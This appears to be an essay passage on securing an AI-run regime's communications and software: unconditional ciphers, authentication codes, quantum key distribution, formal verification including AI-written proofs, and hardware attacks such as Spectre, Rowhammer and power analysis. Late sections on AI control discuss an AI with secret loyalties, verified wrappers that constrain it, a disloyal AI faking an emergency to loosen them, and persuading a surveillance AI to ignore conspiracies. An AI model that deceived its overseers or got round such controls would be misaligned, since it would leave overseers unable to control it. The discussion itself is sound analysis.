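The best-known unbreakable cipher is the one-time pad, which Claude Shannon proved secure in the 1940s. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. To produce the ciphertext, the sender compares the message with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The receiver compares the ciphertext with the key in the same way to recover the message.

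Suppose the regime's central AI sends a robot one of four orders: 00 for "stay", 01 for "patrol", 10 for "return" and 11 for "open the dam". An attacker intercepts the ciphertext 01. There are four possible keys.

| Key | Order that would give the ciphertext 01 |
|---|---|
| 00 | 01, patrol |
| 01 | 00, stay |
| 10 | 11, open the dam |
| 11 | 10, return |

Each order fits exactly one key, and the keys are equally likely. Suppose the attacker already thought there was a 70% chance of "stay" and a 10% chance of each other order. The chance that the order was "stay" and the ciphertext was 01 is 0.7 × ¼. The total chance of getting 01 is (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) × ¼, or ¼. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.7 again, so the attacker has learned nothing about the order. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because trying every key produces a list of every possible order. The same argument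 works for messages of any length, though the attacker can still see how long the message is and when it was sent.

The one-time pad works in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds. AI Frontiers describes encryption as impossible in the first three, but that holds only for encryption with short keys.

Shannon also proved that this security requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If the key in the example had only one bit, there would be two possible keys, and the attacker could decrypt 01 with both and rule out at least two of the four orders.

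The sender can't reuse the key either. Comparing two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels out the key and shows where the two messages differ. During the Second World War, a Soviet manufacturer printed duplicates of thousands of pages of key, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages in a project called Venona.

Sending orders takes a manageable amount of key. A robot that received a thousand bytes every second for a century would need about 3 terabytes of key, which fits on one hard drive. Surveillance would need far more. One video stream per person, at a million bits a second, would use about 4 terabytes a year for each person watched.

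### Authentication without assumptions

The one-time pad doesn't stop anyone from changing a message. An attacker who guesses that the order was "stay" can flip both bits of the ciphertext so that the robot reads "open the dam". A regime would probably care more about preventing such changes than about keeping the order secret.

Mark Wegman and Larry Carter of IBM showed around 1980 how to build authentication codes that are secure against unlimited computing power. A small version uses arithmetic that wraps round to 0 at 17. The sender and the robot share two secret random numbers, *r* and *s*, each from 0 to 16. The tag for a message *m* is *r* × *m* + *s*. If *r* is 5, *s* is 9 and the message is 3, the tag is 24, which wraps round to 7.

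An attacker sees the message 3 and the tag 7. For each of the 17 possible values of *r*, exactly one value of *s* would have given that tag, so all 17 remain equally likely. To replace the message with 4, the attacker needs the tag 4*r* + *s*, which is *r* more than the old tag, or 7 + *r*. Each value of *r* gives a different tag, so any guess has a 1 in 17 chance of being right, however powerful the attacker's computer.

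A real system would use about 2¹²⁸ possible values instead of 17, which makes the chance 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The two sides can keep the same *r* for many messages, because a fresh *s* hides it each time. Each message therefore uses up 128 bits (16 bytes) of new key.

Suppose a regime sends a billion short messages a second for a million years and an attacker tries to replace every one. That makes about 3.2 × 10²² attempts. The chance that any of them ever succeeds is at most

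3.2 × 10²² × 3 × 10⁻³⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶,

or about one in ten quadrillion. Longer messages have to go through the calculation in 16-byte pieces, and the chance grows with the number of pieces. For thousand-byte orders it would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a slightly longer tag would bring it back down.

The fresh keys for all those messages come to about 5 × 10²³ bytes. Spread over a million years, they would fill about 17,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each year, plus the same number for the receivers. A single robot that received one order a second for the whole million years would need only 17 drives in total.

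Much of today's web traffic uses tags of this design, but with *s* generated from one short key by a cipher such as AES. This saves the 16 bytes per message but makes the security computational again.

The Wegman–Carter bound follows from a few lines of algebra, and no new mathematics could overturn it. No period without a successful attack, however long, could give that much assurance about AES.

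### Where the keys come from

The algebra assumes that the keys are random, that only the two parties have them, and that the machines compute the tags correctly.

Randomness has to come from a physical process, such as electrical noise or the behaviour of single photons. Software can't stretch a short random key into a long one without making the security computational again. A faulty random number generator can also produce keys that look random but an attacker can predict.

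Delivering the keys is mostly a logistical problem, because a person or robot has to carry the drives. Sending new keys encrypted with old ones gains nothing, since a one-time pad uses up as much key as it delivers. Until the keys are used, anyone who secretly copies either drive can read and forge everything that depends on it, and the copying may leave no trace. The machines should therefore erase each piece of key as soon as they have used it.

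No authentication code helps if the robot's software has a flaw like the missing length check described earlier.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution could replace the couriers. In the first version, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, the sender encodes random bits in the polarisation of single photons. For each photon, the sender chooses at random between an upright and a diagonal setting, and the receiver independently does the same. The receiver reads the right bit if their settings match and a random bit if they don't. They then announce their settings, but not their bits, and keep only the bits for which the settings matched.

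An eavesdropper has to measure each photon before anyone announces the settings. Half of those measurements will use the wrong setting and disturb the photon, and the receiver will then read the wrong bit half the time. About a quarter of the kept bits will therefore be wrong. If the two sides compare 100 of those bits on a perfect line, their chance of missing this eavesdropper is about three in ten trillion. Real lines also cause errors, so the two sides estimate how much an eavesdropper could have learned and shorten the key until that knowledge is almost useless.

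The security of quantum key distribution depends on quantum mechanics instead of an unproved claim about computation. But the sender and receiver still need to authenticate their announcements, or an attacker could intercept them and exchange separate keys with each side. They can authenticate the first round using Wegman–Carter tags and a short shared key, which somebody has to deliver, then use some of the new key to authenticate the next round. They could instead use signatures for the first round, and an attacker who learned to forge those signatures only afterwards could not recover the key.

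In practice, attackers have targeted the devices. In 2010 a group led by Lars Lydersen and Vadim Makarov shone bright light into the photon detectors of two commercial systems. The light made the detectors respond only to signals the attacker chose, so the attacker could copy the whole key without causing extra errors. Later designs remove that weakness by letting an untrusted party do all the detecting, but users must still trust the photon sources.

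The most cautious designs test the devices by checking for correlations that only quantum mechanics can produce. In 2022 a team at Oxford used such a test on two trapped ions two metres apart and generated 95,628 bits of key in about eight hours, enough for one 128-bit tag every 39 seconds. Even these designs assume the devices don't leak. In 2013 Jonathan Barrett, Roger Colbeck and Adrian Kent showed that a dishonest manufacturer could build devices that remember old keys and reveal them through the public announcements of later rounds.

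Distance is another problem. Good optical fibre loses about 99% of the light every 100 kilometres. A source that sent a billion photons a second through 1,000 kilometres of it would get one through about every 3,000 years. Long networks therefore decrypt and re-encrypt the key at relay stations, and an insider could steal it at any of them. The line from Beijing to Shanghai has 32 stations. Satellites can cover longer distances, and quantum repeaters might eventually remove the need to trust the relays. The US National Security Agency advises against quantum key distribution for national security systems, partly because of its cost and the extra risk from insiders.

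A regime that already controlled the roads would gain little from a quantum link, because one 30-terabyte drive delivered each year supplies as much key as a link running continuously at 7.6 million bits a second. The link's main advantage is that the key doesn't exist until shortly before the machines use it, so there is no stockpile of drives to steal. That might justify the expense for a few very important connections.

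### Why signatures are different

No similar method can make public-key signatures secure without unproved assumptions, because a forger with unlimited computing power can always find the secret key by trial and error. Someone might someday prove that every physically possible forger would fail, but that would require the kind of specific lower bound that nobody knows how to prove.

A regime could do without signatures for its own commands. The central AI would share a separate key with each robot, so a captured robot would reveal only the key for orders addressed to it. With 10,000 robots, that takes 10,000 keys. Direct messages between every pair of robots would require about 50 million more, though the robots could send those messages through the centre instead. AI Frontiers suggests dividing such a centre among several authorities by secret sharing, which splits a key into parts and can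 also be secure against unlimited computing power.

A regime can't use shared keys to prove anything to people it doesn't trust, because anyone who has the key needed to check a tag can also forge one. In 1990 David Chaum and Sandra Roijakkers devised signatures that withstand unlimited computing power, but only a fixed group can check them, and each member needs secret information in advance. If citizens in a distant century want to check that their constitution is the one the founders signed, they will have to trust an ordinary signature, which relies on an unproved assumption, or compare the text with copies their ancestors kept.

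## Can software be proved free of exploitable flaws?

Programmers usually look for flaws like the robot's missing length check by testing, but tests cover very few of the possible inputs. An order of 1,000 characters, each with 256 possible values, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ forms. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical specification of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it for every possible input.

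### A proof about five lines of code

Suppose the robot has 1,000 places in its memory for an incoming order, numbered 0 to 999. This program copies the order into them.

```
if length > 1000: reject the message and stop
i = 0
while i < length:
    buffer[i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Under the specification, the program must never write outside places 0 to 999, and the buffer must hold the message when copying is finished.

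Nobody could check the loop on every possible message, so the proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that *length* is at most 1,000, *i* is at most *length*, and the first *i* characters are in the buffer.

The invariant is true at the start, when *i* is 0 and the program has copied nothing. During a pass, *i* is less than *length*, so *i* is at most 999 and the program writes inside the buffer. The program then adds 1 to *i*, which is still no greater than *length*, and one more character is in place, so the invariant remains true. The loop must end, because the gap between *i* and *length* shrinks by 1 with each pass. When it ends, *i* equals *length* and the whole message is in the buffer.

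If the programmer had typed ≤ instead of < in the third line, *i* could reach 1,000 inside the loop, and the proof would fail at the step that needs *i* to be at most 999. A tester would see the overflow only by trying a message of exactly 1,000 characters.

Proofs about real software run to hundreds of thousands of lines, too many for people to check reliably. Researchers therefore write them in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, whose small core program accepts each step only if it follows from fixed logical rules.

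The proof guarantees only what is in the specification, and this one has no rule about reading. If a sender declares a length of 900 but sends only ten characters, the program also copies the 890 characters next to the message in memory. A robot that repeated its orders back for confirmation would then send out those extra characters, including any secrets in them. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in software that protected much of the web, leaked passwords and keys in this way.

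Designers who want software proved free of exploitable flaws can write only programs they know how to prove and rewrite the rest. If they can't tell whether a loop will end, for instance, they can add a counter that stops it after a million passes. People sometimes object that Alan Turing ruled out this kind of proof in 1936. Turing showed that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and later work extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. These results are about methods that must work for every program, and a designer needs one that works only for the programs they choose to write.

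### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel determines which memory and devices each program may use, so an attacker who controls the kernel controls the whole machine. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof for a kernel called seL4. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the work took about 22 person-years.

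About 20 of those person-years went into the proof, which was some 200,000 lines long. Almost half of that effort produced tools and methods that other projects could reuse. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports the team's estimate that a similar project would take 8 person-years, about twice the effort needed without a proof. The proof also uncovered many more bugs than testing did. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) records that the team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification.

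The first theorem was that the C code does only what the specification allows. Later theorems established that the kernel stops programs from changing or learning data without permission. *It's Time* (2016) notes that the proofs extend to the compiled binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. For that version, users don't need to trust the compiler, which translates C into those instructions.

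The proof has a trusted base, everything it takes for granted. *HYDRA* (2017) lists what the main theorem assumes:

- The hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct.
- The hardware works as documented, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off or trustworthy.
- No information leaks through the timing of operations.

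An attacker who makes one of these assumptions false can take over the machine without contradicting the theorem. The assumption about the processor is the hardest to do without, and the next section discusses it.

seL4 is also very small. The Linux kernel has around 40 million lines, and seL4 leaves most of the corresponding work to programs outside itself. A patrol robot would still need software for its camera, radio and motors. seL4 can stop a flaw in the camera software from spreading to the motors, but the flaw is still there.

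Each new version needs further proof, which used to be slow to produce. Proofcraft, which maintains the seL4 proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026 (Proofcraft 2026). Until June 2026, the proof that information couldn't leak also required developers to give each group of programs a share of processor time that stayed fixed while the system ran.

### Tests of verified software

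CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the original program should. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a test of CompCert and several ordinary compilers. They generated random C programs, translated each one with different compilers and compared the answers the translations gave. If two answers differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

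Yang's team found more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. They spent about six processor-years testing CompCert for wrong translations and found none in its proved parts. Its early errors came from an unproved part that read the source program. Another problem was that the description of the processor set no limit on the size of a number inside one type of instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that its proof allowed but the real processor could not represent.

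DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional attackers test verified software on aircraft. Its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Before the rebuild, the attackers could easily take over the quadcopter. They later spent six weeks on the rebuilt version, with access to its source code, and found no way in. On the helicopter, they started with control of one part of the onboard computer, but seL4 kept that part separate from the rest, and they never reached the flight controls.

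The engineers hadn't proved everything on either aircraft. They wrote some components in restricted languages that prevent memory errors, and they divided the system so that one compromised part couldn't command the others. The exercise is therefore good evidence for the whole approach, but it doesn't isolate how much the proofs contributed. Six weeks without a successful attack is also very weak evidence that a system would stay secure for a million years.

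### Flaws that the proofs missed

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers. None was in the proved rules for keeping the computers in agreement. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected those rules to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could have let an incorrect program pass verification.

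Similar flaws still turn up. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, by feeding it many malformed files. The attempt exposed a memory overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was sound. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. Twelve days later, it reported more bugs in Cryspen's code for ML-DSA signatures.

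Proofs that covered more of the code might have eliminated these bugs. The 2017 KRACK attack on Wi-Fi is more worrying because it worked even though the proof was right.

A phone joining a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2 exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. The phone starts using the key after the third message and sends the fourth as confirmation. It then encrypts each packet it sends using the key and a counter value that must never repeat. In 2005, researchers at Stanford published a proof that the exchange leaves both sides with the same key and that nobody else can learn it.

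Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way round this. Their attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point gets no reply to the third and sends it again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets its counter. It now scrambles new packets in the same way as earlier ones, and the attacker can compare the two to cancel out the key, as the American codebreakers did with the reused Soviet pads. Some Android phones were more vulnerable still, because they replaced the key with one made up of zeros.

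The attacker never learned the key the two sides agreed on, so the 2005 theorem remained true. The specification had no rule about how often a phone could install a key. Checking the proof by computer wouldn't have helped, because the reasoning contained no error. The omission went unnoticed for twelve years in one of the most widely used security protocols in the world.

A specification is usually much shorter than the program it describes, so people can examine it more closely. But the people who write it can forbid only the kinds of failure they have thought of. The record of broken ciphers gives some idea of how long a scheme will probably last, but nobody has a comparable record for specifications.

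### AI-written proofs

Verification was rare because proofs took so much labour to write, until AI took over most of that work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) argued that language models suit this work unusually well, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step a model invents and the model can try again. Several projects confirmed this within a year.

One of the most thorough proofs is about xv6, a small operating system that MIT wrote for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote most of the proof in 102 days, while the two researchers designed the approach and many of the intermediate steps. If both worked on it full-time, they spent a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the whole proof has about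 1.6 million.

Their proof also covers several things that the main seL4 theorem assumed to work correctly, including the start-up code, the assembly code and a disk controller that writes directly to memory. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in reply. This holds however the work is divided among the processor's cores, and even if the power fails and comes back in the meantime.

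The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical description of the RISC-V processor. The proof relies on that description, so errors in the trusted base are a practical concern. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system will reply, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. It doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets either. A robot whose software satisfied the theorem could still ignore an urgent order or leak a key.

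In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied AI-written proofs to software in everyday use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

The project started with test programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs by sending these programs huge numbers of random inputs. Each program passes its input to some part of a library. After fixing bugs in some of the libraries, Claude proved that 239 of the programs would finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of random testing could cover them.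 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took only a few weeks.

The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and it assumes a simplified mathematical model of Linux. The same library compiled for a phone or an ordinary server would need another proof. The guarantee also excludes any function that the 239 test programs never call.

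Even so, ruling out memory errors across all deployed software would be a huge gain. Microsoft and Google have each found that memory errors account for about 70% of the serious security flaws in some of their largest products. Many of the rest are logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks a rule its designers intended. As Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out, these rarely produce the signals that automated tools look for. For example, accepting any order with a blank signature would not make a robot crash, so a proof that the robot never crashes would not reveal the flaw.

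Proofs can also cover rules like that one if somebody writes them down. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, but anyone relying on it has to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. One person reading carefully, at a hundred lines an hour, could read those in six or seven weeks.

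EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for two-person conversations, not the whole library. A proof that software uses a cryptographic scheme correctly also gives little protection if somebody breaks the scheme.

Both projects proved facts about compiled binaries, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the result. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes what is probably the first published proof to follow an ordinary Linux program from start to finish on x86, the processor design used in most servers. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) welcomes this approach but points out that the descriptions of the processor and of Linux still need checking.

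Keles is more concerned about the large number of new proofs. Other researchers have spent years reading the specifications of seL4 and CompCert and building further systems on them, and have still found bugs. Nobody has examined most AI-written specifications as closely. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove.

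For much existing software, nobody has written down what correct behaviour would be. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate parts of the main Python interpreter into Lean. Python has a reference manual, but it barely covers odd cases, such as an object that changes a list while the program is searching it, so the agents copied what the existing code did and proved facts about the copy. They produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

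### Could a proof hold against a superintelligence?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI much more intelligent than its makers. A more capable attacker is better at finding flaws, but even it cannot do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to write the proofs, which people could use without trusting the AI because a simple machine can check them.

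One proposal is to build computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the chip's rules. Similar checks would control drones, factories and machines that make DNA. The top-level rules would set how the rules can be changed, for example by a voting procedure.

Their central claim is right for software like the five-line program. If the processor works correctly, no message can make that program write to place 1,000. This guarantee is stronger than that of AES or a digital signature because it doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve. The projects of 2026 also support their forecast that AI would soon make such proofs practical.

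Andrew Dickson replied in a 2024 essay that this certainty doesn't carry over from programs to the physical world. A proof is about a mathematical model, and nobody has a good enough model for many of the dangers that Tegmark and Omohundro discuss. A DNA machine that made only provably harmless sequences would need a formal account of what harms a human body. Biologists can't supply one, and a faster proof-writing AI wouldn't change that. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to measure the real situation accurately and check that it hadn't changed since.

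Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) describes a similar problem. According to the conversation, researchers could then verify only simple requirements, such as keeping a number within a range. Steinhardt expected it to get harder to specify what matters as systems dealt more with the outside world. Researchers can now verify much richer requirements, as the Signal and xv6 proofs show. But those requirements still concern data going into and out of computers, so the difficulty Steinhardt expected with the outside world remains.

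A defender of provable safety can answer that engineers choose what they build. They could make a lock or a power switch simple enough to model well, just as programmers can avoid writing programs they can't prove safe. This works for many machines, but not for human bodies or societies, which nobody designed to be easy to model.

Even simple-looking specifications can leave out what matters. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that met this specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password. They also mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A computer that refused to launch without the correct code would have met its specification, but anyone who guessed the code could still have given the order.

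Neural networks, which modern AI systems are built from, are even harder to verify. In 2017 a team at Stanford proved properties of some small networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the team could state precisely when it should advise a turn. A large language model accepts any text, and no formula separates its good answers from its bad ones. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most provably safe systems will not be neural networks. They hope AI can learn a task and then turn what it learned into ordinary code, but nobody has done this for a general-purpose AI.

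### What a regime could prove

A dominant institution could specify much of the software it depends on. The kernel in each robot should keep programs out of one another's memory, as seL4 does. The robot should act on an order only if the order has a valid tag and the robot has not already carried it out. The store that holds the institution's signing key should never release it, and should sign a software update only after certain named people have approved the update. A robot should load an AI only if the fingerprint of its weights matches the one on record.

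AI could probably already write proofs for each of these rules, at least for simple machines. The proofs wouldn't weaken with age, so a regime that stopped changing its software could rely on them for as long as the hardware still matched the proofs' model of it. If it kept changing the software, it would need new proofs at each handover, perhaps tens of thousands of times in a million years. The fall in cost makes that look affordable, but each change could also introduce an error in a specification.

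None of these proofs would show that the enforcing AI is loyal. The check on its weights confirms only that they match the recorded weights, which may already contain a secret loyalty.

To rule that out, the regime would need a specification of loyalty, and the lock-in argument gives a reason to doubt that it could write one. The regime keeps the founders' goals in an AI because written rules can't settle every future dilemma. If the founders could state mathematically exactly which actions served their values, a much simpler program could enforce those values. They need the AI's judgement for the cases they can't specify in advance.

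The regime might settle for proving that the AI never does specific things, such as sending an order to change its own weights. Even this might be infeasible for a large network. If an AI misbehaved only on an input that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a huge number, the regime would fail to find a proof but might never learn why. The regime could refuse to use any AI without a proof, but at present that would mean using no powerful AI.

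A more practical option is to place the AI behind a small verified program that blocks forbidden orders. The program might let the AI move only ten robots at a time, or require a second AI's approval before any robot fires a weapon. These limits would hold however clever the AI was, as long as the hardware worked. But they would also hamper a loyal AI facing a sudden revolt. If the regime loosened them for emergencies, a disloyal AI would have a reason to fake an emergency.

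Subjects could exploit the same weakness from outside. An AI that watches people has to read what they write and listen to what they say, and someone might find words that persuade it to ignore a conspiracy or order the arrest of a loyal official. The attack could succeed even though the kernel kept every program in its own memory and the robots checked every tag before carrying out the arrest.

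## Can the hardware and tools beneath verified software be trusted?

A proof about software such as seL4 assumes that the processor works as documented and that memory returns whatever a program stored there. Attackers have made both assumptions false on ordinary computers. They have also found ways to tamper with chips, random numbers and the tools that programmers use.

### Processors

Suppose a robot keeps its 16 patrol routes in a table. Its program checks that a requested route number is within the table's range, reads the value stored there, and uses that value to pick one of 256 entries in a second table. A proof can guarantee that the program never acts on a route number outside the first table's range.

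Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* how to steal secrets from such a program anyway. The processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for the table's size to arrive from memory. To save time, it predicts the result of the check from past results and carries on. An attacker with a program on the same processor first sends many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then requests route 5,000, where the memory holds part of a secret key. The processor reads the secret, say 83, and fetches entry 83 of the second table. When the check fails, the processor discards its results, but entry 83 stays in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The attacker times a read of each entry, and entry 83 comes back fastest.

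The program met its specification throughout. A processor's official description covers the results of instructions but not how long they take, and the proofs built on it left out timing too. The seL4 verification has no concept of time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, so the proof has to assume that timing leaks nothing. Meltdown, a related attack published alongside Spectre, let ordinary programs on Intel processors read the kernel's memory.

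Software changes and new chips stopped Meltdown. Spectre is harder to stop because processors get much of their speed from prediction. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi, 2019) found no complete software remedy, and Google's Chrome browser began relying on separate processes to keep websites' data apart. In August 2026, two MIT researchers got past Intel's and AMD's defences by exploiting a gap of a few nanoseconds between cleaning the processor and using it. They read Linux's password file in 18 minutes, according to Bada's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (2026).

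Simpler or newer processor designs are also vulnerable. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that some commercial processors in the RISC-V family, which many of the recent AI-written proofs rely on, are vulnerable to every major variant of Spectre. Manufacturers don't always know what their own chips leak. AMD had said that its Zen 5 processors were immune to two flaws published in 2025, but it withdrew that claim in November 2026 and disclosed a third flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026).

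The best reply is to extend the proofs to cover timing. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) worked towards this for seL4. Whenever their kernel switches between groups of programs, it clears the processor's hidden state and waits until the longest time the clearing could take has passed, so the delay reveals nothing. Mainstream processors had no instruction that cleared everything, so the team used an open RISC-V design with a new instruction that did. Their proof covers a single core, assumes the hardware meets a list of requirements, and had not yet been joined to the main seL4 proofs.

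*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) went further by proving that the cycle-by-cycle timing of a small processor, including its branch prediction, depends only on information that the specification allows to leak. For programs that keep secrets out of that information, the proof rules out even timing leaks that nobody has discovered. It doesn't cover power use or attackers with physical access, and the processor runs only one thread with a minimal set of instructions. A regime could accept those limits in a machine that checks signatures, but not in the chips that run its AI.

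### Memory

Most computers store each bit of working memory (DRAM) as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row of cells about 30 times a second. Opening one row over and over disturbs the rows beside it, and with enough repetitions some of their bits flip before the next refresh, an effect called Rowhammer.

*From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that in 2014, an attacker had to open a row of memory about 140,000 times to flip a bit in a neighboring row. By 2020, opening the rows on both sides about 4,800 times each was enough. For DDR5, the latest generation, the number has stayed between 5,000 and 12,000 per row. An attacker can open rows 620,000 times between refreshes, or 310,000 times for each of the two rows, which is about 60 times what the weakest DDR5 chips can withstand.

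In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used Rowhammer to take control of a kernel by flipping bits in the records of which memory a program may use. A hijacked camera program in the robot could do the same to the records that block its access to the motors. seL4's code would still be correct, but it would be using altered data.

Memory makers responded by refreshing the neighbours of any row that a program opens suspiciously often, but attackers keep finding patterns that this defence misses. In September 2025 researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used an attack called Phoenix to gain full control of a DDR5 desktop computer. They tested 15 modules, all made by SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*.

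A defence that combines two sound methods can still fail when it switches between them. Microsoft's Sigries counts row openings while traffic is light and refreshes neighbouring rows at random when traffic is heavy. Each method is safe if no row has already accumulated openings when it starts. But a row can leave the random method with hundreds of openings, which the counter misses because it restarts from zero. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that an attacker who targeted many parts of memory in turn could cause a failure in about a second, compared with 13 years if the random method ran alone. They had to infer Microsoft's settings, so the deployed version may do better.

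A designer can avoid Rowhammer altogether with static memory, which holds each bit in a small powered circuit instead of a leaking charge. Static memory takes up far more space per bit, which matters little in a signature checker but rules it out for storing a large AI.

### Why error correction is not enough

Servers often use memory that adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Three flips can leave the data one bit away from a different valid word, and the memory then changes it to that wrong word. Three random flips in one word are extremely rare, but in 2019 Lucian Cojocar and colleagues in Amsterdam caused them on purpose. Reads take longer when the memory has to repair a bit, so they used the delay to find vulnerable bits one at a time, then flipped several together.

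Majority voting among stored copies of a constitution has the same weakness, and adding copies helps only if the new ones are harder for a saboteur to reach.

Authentication codes and signatures also catch deliberate changes, so the attacker's next target is the machine that checks them. Most servers start up with firmware based on EDK II, an open-source project. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw dating from 2008 that AI models at Google and Anthropic each found there in 2026. While a server loads its operating system over a network, an attacker can send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed area of memory, like the long order sent to the robot. Google's researchers used the overflow to rewrite the firmware's signature checks. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, the feature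 meant to prevent this, was still switched on.

Machines can also send a signed report of the software they are running, which a regime might use to confirm that a distant robot still runs the right AI. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how a team at ETH Zurich attacked AMD's version of these reports. The team started with control of a server's firmware and management software, and corrupted a protection table as the machine started up. They then copied a harmless program's fingerprint into a malicious program's record, and the chip signed a false report with its genuine key.

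A regime could move such checks to a separate, simple device that the machine under inspection cannot write to. The device's software, including its start-up code, would be small enough to verify.

### Power, sound and heat

Paul Kocher, who later led the Spectre work, showed in 1996 that the time a device takes to use a secret key can reveal the key. Simple RSA software squares a number for every bit of the key and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. How long the multiplication takes depends on the message, so an attacker times the device on many messages and checks whether it tends to take longer on those that would make the multiplication slow. If it does, the bit is 1. The attacker then repeats the test for the next bit.

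In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that a device's power use can also reveal its key. Against AES, the attacker records the device's power use over many encryptions, guesses one byte of the key, and uses the guess to predict one bit of an intermediate result in each encryption. The attacker then sorts the recordings into two piles by that bit and averages each pile. The averages differ clearly only if the guess is right. A 16-byte key therefore takes at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. Other researchers have recovered keys from the sounds and radio waves that computers give off.

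Engineers defend against timing attacks by writing programs whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. They defend against power analysis by splitting each secret value into random shares, so that no single share reveals anything. If there is enough electrical noise, each added share multiplies the number of power recordings an attacker needs. Proofs of this usually assume that the shares leak separately. In 2005 Stefan Mangard and colleagues broke an AES chip protected this way, because the signals on its wires changed briefly before settling, and those changes combined the shares.

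A regime can put its central machines in shielded buildings, but enemies can capture a patrol robot and measure it for as long as they like. This is another reason to give each robot its own key.

### Chips altered in the factory

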